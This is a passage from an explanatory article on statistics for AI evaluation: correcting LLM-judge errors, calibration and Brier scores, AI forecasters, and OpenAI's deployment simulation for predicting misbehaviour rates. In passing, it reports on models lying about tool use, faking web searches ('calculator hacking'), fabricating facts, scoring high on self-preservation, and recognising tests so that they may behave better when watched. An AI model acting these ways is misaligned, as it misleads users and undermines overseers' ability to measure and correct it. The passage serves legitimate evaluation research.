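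A developer could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps, assuming an unlimited supply of judged items and the Rogan-Gladen correction. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity makes the estimate more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the range is about 1% to 99%. With this correction, even a very good judge may therefore add nothing to a random sample of human labels when misbehaviour is rare. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

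### Sharing one correction across models

Labels are expensive, so a developer might measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every model. The correction then subtracts the same constant from every judged rate and divides every result by the same J. As long as J is positive, this keeps the ranking the same and widens the gaps between models, including models ranked in the wrong order. In the example with judged rates of 0.72 and 0.681, applying the first chatbot's correction to both gives 0.70 and 0.635. The second chatbot's true rate is 4 points higher than the first's, but its judged rate is about 4 points lower and its corrected rate is 6.5 points lower.

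Fiedler found a severe case of this on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B (76.6% against 71.8%). The table shows the estimated difference with two judges, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
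| No correction | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one per model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, one per model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which put Gemma behind before any correction, with a difference of −0.127. The shared correction divided this difference by Qwen's J of 0.382, giving −0.33. The uncorrected estimate was already wrong, and the corrected one was 2.6 times as large. The true difference lay well outside its interval.

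Applying a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each model removed the false confidence, but the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.094 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. However, its estimate of Gemma's lead was about three times too large.

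Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance. Their true accuracies in mathematics were almost equal, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). Measuring J also requires labels for every model, which uses up much of the saving.

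Correcting each model's rate separately can fix errors in a ranking, but it also adds separate noise to each rate. Lee and colleagues tested this on the six Chatbot Arena models, using 100 random splits of the data into labelled and unlabelled parts. The table shows how often each method recovered the models' exact order.

| Judge | Share of data labelled | Exact order, no correction | Exact order, corrected |
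|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so correcting its rates with only a few labels made the ranking worse overall. A developer may do better to use the raw rates from a good judge to find the best model, and the corrected rates to report how good each model is.

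Errors can also cancel in a comparison. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both judged rates were more than twice the true ones, but the gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck. J was below 0.2 for both models, so if the judge's error rates had been the same for each, the judged gap would have been less than a fifth of the true one.

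### Errors that depend on the model being judged

Judges' errors differ between models partly because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones.

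Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer as correct when it matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, and the judge also gets 55 of those right, so both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, and the judge also gets 75 of those right, so both are wrong on five. If they give the same wrong answer on three of those, the judge marks 75 + 3 = 78 of the stronger model's answers as correct. The measured gap between the two models is then 14 points, while the true gap is 30.

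The ranking stays the same in this example, but a judge's bias towards related models can change it. Kim and colleagues found that judges often inflated the accuracy of models from their own provider more than that of other models. If the weaker model in the example shared 90% of its wrong answers with the judge instead of 60%, its score would rise from 64 to 68.5, and it could overtake a better, unrelated model. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of judge and model separately. However, their experiment simplifies judging, since most judges read an answer's reasoning and don't just compare the answer with their own.

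A judge may also prefer its own writing. It is hard to measure this because a model that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared judges' scores with human ones on 5,364 answers by nine models. In simplified form, they fitted

judge's score = a + b · human score + c · (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0),

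with a further term for answers by models of the same family. The number c is how much more the judge gives its own answers than equally good answers by others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for themselves, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

Part of this pattern could come from noise in the human scores. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, a model that scores its own answers accurately will seem biased towards itself if it is strong and against itself if it is weak. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both fit this explanation, so the estimates of c may partly reflect the quality of the answers.

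Judges don't always give higher scores to models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. In Bloom's published results, which used a Claude model as the judge, the Claude models had the lowest rates overall, but Claude Opus 4.1, the same model as the judge, was rated at 85% for self-preservation. These results alone don't show whether the judge was lenient towards its family. Testing that would require enough hand-labelled transcripts from each developer's models to compare the judge's error rates.

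Asking the same judge several times doesn't remove such errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated verdicts by a small Qwen3 model on a difficult set of comparisons. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Stronger judges had less bias but still had some. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Showing each pair in both orders can offset that bias, but it can't correct a preference for one model's style.

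### Correlation, agreement and absolute error

Some researchers test a judge's agreement with people as well as its correlation with them. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If people give the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often and a judge grades every answer one point lower, the correlation is 1, but the judge never gives an answer the same grade as the people do. They would agree 19% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.23.

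In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges for both correlation and agreement with human annotators. The judges scored 1,994 answers for accuracy by comparing them with reference answers, as three human annotators had done. Thirty-six judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Of these, 27 also had a kappa about as high as the annotators had with one another, or higher. Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone isn't enough to validate a judge.

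Correlation and agreement can differ in principle, but the data hardly show it. The nine judges that failed the second test all had correlations of 0.823 or less, and the 27 that passed all had at least 0.826, so a slightly stricter correlation threshold would have selected the same judges. The two measures did differ among weaker judges. Nemotron-Mini-4B and Qwen2.5-7B had almost identical correlations of 0.671 and 0.670, but their kappas were 0.615 and 0.532. A judge probably has little room to be consistently harsh when it has a reference answer and only a few possible scores. It has more room when it rates open-ended behaviour on Bloom's ten-point scale.

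A high kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. Suppose 30 of 100 transcripts show some behaviour. Judge A misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 others, while judge B misses none and wrongly flags 20. Judge B has the higher kappa (0.60 against 0.52), but it gives a rate of 50%, while judge A gives the correct 30%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the human ones | 80% | 80% |
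| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Judged rate (true rate 30%) | 30% | 50% |

Judge B has the higher kappa, but its judged rate is 20 points too high. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors mostly go in one direction, so anyone who publishes a rate should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a judge's scores ranked attempts separately from how closely they matched the true scores in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They gave the judge, a small Qwen model, two sets of grading instructions, one generic and one that a language model had rewritten to fit labelled examples. The judge then scored 56 attempts by AI agents to buy a requested product in WebShop, a simulated online shop that computes the true score from 0 to 1.

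| Instructions | Spearman correlation with true score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 0.410 | 0.336 |
| Generic | 0.370 | 0.288 |

The rewritten instructions led to more extreme scores, such as 0.2 and 1.0. Quinn and colleagues say that this improved the ranking but made the scores less accurate. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for the better ranking. The 95% interval for the difference in absolute error was 0.018 to 0.083, but they didn't test the difference in correlation, which was 0.04 and well within what chance could produce with 56 attempts.

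Their other test, on customer-service tasks, shows that a judged success rate can also be nearly right when the judge can't tell success from failure. The agents succeeded in 10 of 62 attempts (16.1%). With the generic instructions, the judge reported 11 successes (17.7%), but only two of them were real. Its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. It passed 20% of the successful attempts (its sensitivity) and 17.3% of the failed ones (its false-positive rate). If those rates held and the agents improved until they succeeded half the time, the judged rate would rise only to about 19%.

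## Forecasts and stated confidence

The judge on the customer-service tasks estimated the success rate almost correctly but couldn't distinguish successes from failures. Similarly, a forecaster who gives every event the base rate is calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers therefore grade forecasts with scores that depend on both calibration and the ability to distinguish cases, and they can split such a score to see which of the two is lacking.

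### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

As a formula, the Brier score is

BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the probability stated for event i, and y_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the average of −log(probability given to what happened). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes both as proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

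To see why, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is also zero only when p equals q. Many natural alternatives are not minimized at p = q. Under the average absolute error, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, and so does best by reporting p = 1.

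The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If a risk is truly 1%, forecasts of 0.01% and 2% both raise the expected Brier score by about 0.0001, though the first is too low by a factor of 100 and the second too high by a factor of two. The expected logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) rises by 0.036 for the first forecast and 0.003 for the second. The logarithmic score is infinite when an event happens after a forecast of 0%.

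### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k has n_k forecasts of p_k, and a share o_k of its events happen. By the same algebra as before, the group's average score is

(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the rest from the law of total variance: the average variance within groups equals the variance of all outcomes minus the variance between groups. With o as the base rate, this gives

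BS = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration error, which uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them instead of taking their absolute values. The second is the resolution, which is large if events happen much more often in some groups than in others. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves a similar split for the Bregman losses, a family that includes the logarithmic score.

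Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.3. Another gives 0.6 to each event that happens and 0.5 to each one that doesn't. The second forecaster ranks the events perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.223, which is worse than the first forecaster's 0.21.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
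|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 if it happens, 0.5 if not | 0.223 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| The same, recalibrated to 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0 if it happens, 1 if not | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

Recalibration takes the second forecaster from 0.223 to 0, but can't improve the constant forecast of 0.3. The last row illustrates a warning in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). Resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always exactly wrong has as much resolution as one who is always right. High resolution means the forecaster ranks events well only if events happen more often when the forecaster says they are more likely.

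The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of questions. At a base rate of 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099, which looks much better than 0.21 but takes no skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares two models only on prediction markets that both forecast. The uncertainty is then the same for both, so any difference between their scores comes from calibration and resolution.

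### A model's confidence in its own answers

A language model makes a forecast whenever it states how likely its answer is to be right. Other ways to estimate this probability include probing the model's activations and asking the same question several times to see how often the answers agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) recalibrated all three signals and then compared them on factual and mathematical questions, using five small Qwen2.5 models.

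The three signals had nearly the same ECE over all test questions (0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement among ten answers), but each figure covered a different set of questions. Their ECEs differed more on the 842 questions for which all three signals were available.

| Signal | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
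| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence. Its extra calibration error raised its Brier score by 0.006, but its extra resolution lowered it by 0.032, so it had the best (lowest) score. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed near the base rate, much like the forecaster who always says 0.3.

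Even the resolution of stated confidence may be overstated. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and test, which builds the rough difficulty of each test into the signals. The correlation between signals then rose sharply, and they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. Some of the resolution in the table therefore probably comes from differences between tests, and is of little help in identifying the wrong answers within a test.

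Stated confidence also changed with how the researchers asked for it. Rank correlations between three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In one format, the models stated a number from 0 to 100, and they gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In another, they could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should never pass. The models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90.

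Stated confidence does better in models that reason at length before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 17 tasks. It uses AUROC because both stated confidence and agreement may rank answers correctly even when their values are miscalibrated. In mathematics, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.713 when taken from a single answer and 0.814 when averaged over eight answers. Agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.794.

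The average of agreement and stated confidence was better than either signal alone. With only two answers per question, it reached 0.842 in mathematics and beat both signals at eight answers in science and the humanities. With two answers, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so many questions are tied on agreement, and stated confidence can break those ties.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

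A common use of confidence is to let an AI agent handle the tasks it is sure about and send the rest to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a good ranking of tasks by confidence is enough for this, since only the ranking determines which tasks are in, say, the most confident half.

As with a reading budget, however, choosing what share of tasks to automate requires accurate values as well as a correct ranking. Suppose an agent ranks 100 tasks so that every task it will succeed on comes above every task it will fail, and the top 50 are automated. If the agent succeeds on 60 of the 100, all 50 automated tasks succeed. If it succeeds on only 30, the ranking is still perfect, but 20 of the automated tasks fail.

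Ranking has also improved less reliably than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to rank successes above failures generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of tasks that require web browsing and working with files, where some of the newest models did worse. A developer who looked only at calibration would wrongly conclude that agents had become better at recognising their own failures on GAIA.

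Even a good ranking of the AI's mistakes may not show which cases to hand to a person, because handing over a case helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini and from people recruited online, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best routing by confidence raised this to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952.

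Handing questions to people could gain little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence also didn't identify those items, since it was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers. Recalibration didn't help, as expected, because it can't reverse the order of two scores. On the questions where the AI was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending all those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Specialists might have done better than online participants, but a company would still need to know which cases they would do better on.

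### AI forecasters and skilled humans

Forecasting real events is a harder test than rating one's own answers, and AI systems have quickly gained on skilled people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. On its leaderboard of 20 April 2026, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system scored 67.9. Scores are on an index derived from the Brier score, and a higher index is better.

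The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters, but this doesn't prove that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

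The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

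Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. The teams were almost level on this measure even though the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Someone counting only wins would have seen a clear human lead. In the summer season, the bots' score was −0.26, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

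None of these headline scores separates calibration from resolution, but a newer benchmark allows a rough split. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had AI agents forecast 287 events as of 1 July 2026, using only information published before that date. Converting their index back to Brier scores gives 0.173 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.181 for Claude Opus 5.5. The expected calibration error was 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus.

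If each agent's errors were the same size in every band, its calibration error in Murphy's split would be the square of its ECE, or 0.003 for Astra and 0.012 for Opus. The difference of 0.009 would account for the whole gap in Brier score. Opus would then have about the same resolution as Astra, meaning it tells likely from unlikely events about as well, and recalibration alone could close the gap. This estimate is uncertain because uneven errors would change it and 287 questions are few for ten bands. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over the bands.

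Small differences in calibration matter most when an agent competes with a prediction market. On the 54 questions that were also on the market Polymarket, Wang and colleagues found the leading agents about level with the market price. *Foresight Arena* (2026) points out that prices in busy markets are already nearly calibrated. An agent's advantage in Brier score is then roughly

agent's resolution − market's resolution − agent's calibration error,

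which it expects to be only 0.01 to 0.03. An agent with a calibration error of 0.012 could lose most of that.

Market prices also make ForecastBench scores harder to interpret, because forecasters see the prices on some questions. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August scored worse than the price they had been given, and that none reliably beat it. A forecaster who copies the price gets the market's calibration and resolution without any forecasting skill, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

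Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters have now matched top humans on traditional questions. It is still unclear how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as conditional forecasts, which might estimate how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need forecasts like this to choose policies, but only one of the two election outcomes will happen, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

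### Forecasts of catastrophic risk

Forecasts of human extinction are even further from the questions on which anyone has a track record. The largest attempt to collect them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows median probabilities by 2100.

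| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of seven to eight for AI and nuclear war, and by a factor of 100 for engineered pathogens. Both groups consider AI the most likely cause of extinction, but superforecasters put nuclear war second and experts put engineered pathogens second. For catastrophes, superforecasters put nuclear war first and experts put AI first. For both outcomes, the groups agree on the order of two of the three pairs of hazards, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33. The expert figures come from specialists in each hazard, so no single group endorsed the expert ranking. If specialists overrate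 their own field's hazard, and some fields do so more than others, correcting for this could change the order.

Later surveys haven't narrowed the range. In 2024 the institute published the results of an eight-week discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Afterwards, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also from 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. When they asked other respondents how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, and the higher median apparently resulted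 from the change in wording.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the policy. If the same money reduced each extinction risk by the same proportion, someone choosing which risk to work on first would pick AI on either group's figures, but their second choice would depend on which group's figures they used. The size of the probabilities matters most for measures with large downsides. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would prevent 24 million expected deaths on the experts' 3% and about 3 million on the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it would save lives on balance only on the experts' figure. A cheap safety test that reduced the risk by the same amount would be worthwhile on either figure.

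Scoring forecasts of human extinction can hardly settle who is right, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of p gets a Brier score of p² and a logarithmic score of −log(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and both are lowest when p is zero. A forecaster who cared only about the recorded score would therefore do best to state zero, whatever they believed, even though the same rules reward honesty on other questions.

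Survival to 2100 would also provide very little evidence about which figure is better. Its probability is 99.62% on the superforecasters' figure and 97% on the experts'. The ratio is 1.027, so someone who had considered both figures equally plausible would then favour the superforecasters' by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent periods of the same length without extinction. Murphy's split would also need many comparable events, and there are none for human extinction.

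Researchers can instead score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute did this for the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the short-term results don't show which group's long-term probabilities to trust.

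## Predicting how often a released model will misbehave

A developer can find out within weeks of a release how often a new chatbot lies about its work or writes hateful content, so forecasts of these rates can be scored, unlike forecasts of human extinction. In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for forecasting the rates before release. OpenAI also compared past forecasts with the observed rates, so readers can check separately whether the forecasts got the direction of each change right and how close they came to the actual values.

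### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an automated auditor search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
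4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how many answers a grader model flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

They tested this on the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

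### Why hard prompts can't supply a rate

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also give results on hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. The figures for GPT-5.2 show how far off they are:

| Behaviour | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real answers | Overstatement |
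|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 56.0 | 339-fold |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 5.0 | 940-fold |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 88.7 | 44-fold |
| Hate | 2.1% | 17.8 | 118-fold |

No single factor converts one column into the other, and even the order of the categories differs between them. GPT-5.2 failed more often on hard prompts about self-harm than on those about sexual content, but in real use failures on sexual content were 18 times as common.

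If h is the share of real conversations that resemble the hard prompts, then

real rate = h × failure rate on hard prompts + (1 − h) × failure rate on all others.

A test on hard prompts measures only one of these three quantities. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet it failed in 11.4 of every 100,000 real answers.

Developers can still use hard prompts to compare two models, because both models get the same prompts. Hard prompts also produce many failures, so a much smaller sample is enough to detect a difference. But the comparison can favour newer models, because developers choose the prompts to target the weaknesses of older ones. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it expected the two earlier models to do worse on one set of jailbreaks because the attacks were designed to break earlier models.

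Models can also recognise many tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test would underestimate how often it misbehaves after release. Simulated conversations largely avoid this problem.

### Forecasting the direction of a change

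Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which makes 27 changes.

| Size of the real change | Number of changes | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Extremism accounts for part of the gap of 12 to 7. No model failed any of the hard prompts in this category, so they predicted no change in all three releases, and each prediction counts as an error. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. But the three errors also reflect a real weakness of hard prompts, because the actual rate for extremism rose 18-fold in one release and nearly sixfold in another, and the hard prompts detected neither increase.

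Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. These errors matter less for safety, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be small.

Whether a misbehavior rate will rise or fall is easier to forecast than the rate itself, because the method compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, and errors that affect both tend to cancel. For example, the simulated harassment rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The method correctly predicted an increase, but the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was a little over half the real one.

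### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

These figures are less impressive when compared with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. They scored both forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the test of the hypothesis gave p = 0.66. The table shows five of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 answers.

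| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. It predicted a threefold rise, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

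The simulation may still be useful despite the p-value of 0.66, because the score gives common behaviours the most weight, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. It also came closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The error of assuming no change is the size of the change, so selecting large changes keeps only the cases in which that assumption did badly.

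The simulation did better than rates estimated from hard prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### How a correlation of 0.91 can hide large errors

Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and almost any forecast will reflect that. GPT-5.4's real rates ran from 2.2 per 100,000 for remarks about being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts. In base-10 logarithms, the 20 rates have a standard deviation s of about 0.64, while an error by a factor of two is only 0.30. If the errors have a standard deviation e and are unrelated to the true rates, the correlation is

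r = 1 / √(1 + (e/s)²) = 1 / √(1 + (0.30/0.64)²) ≈ 0.90.

Forecasts that are typically wrong by a factor of two should therefore give a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation would stay the same if every forecast were ten times too high, because multiplying by 10 adds the same constant to every logarithm.

The assumption that rates won't change benefits from the same spread. For GPT-5.4, its correlation with the real rates is 0.87, against 0.88 for the simulation, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. Most of the correlation therefore comes from fabricated facts being common and praise for extremists being rare, which OpenAI already knew. A developer deciding on a release wants to know how each rate will change, so the correlation should be between predicted and real changes.

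### Sources of error

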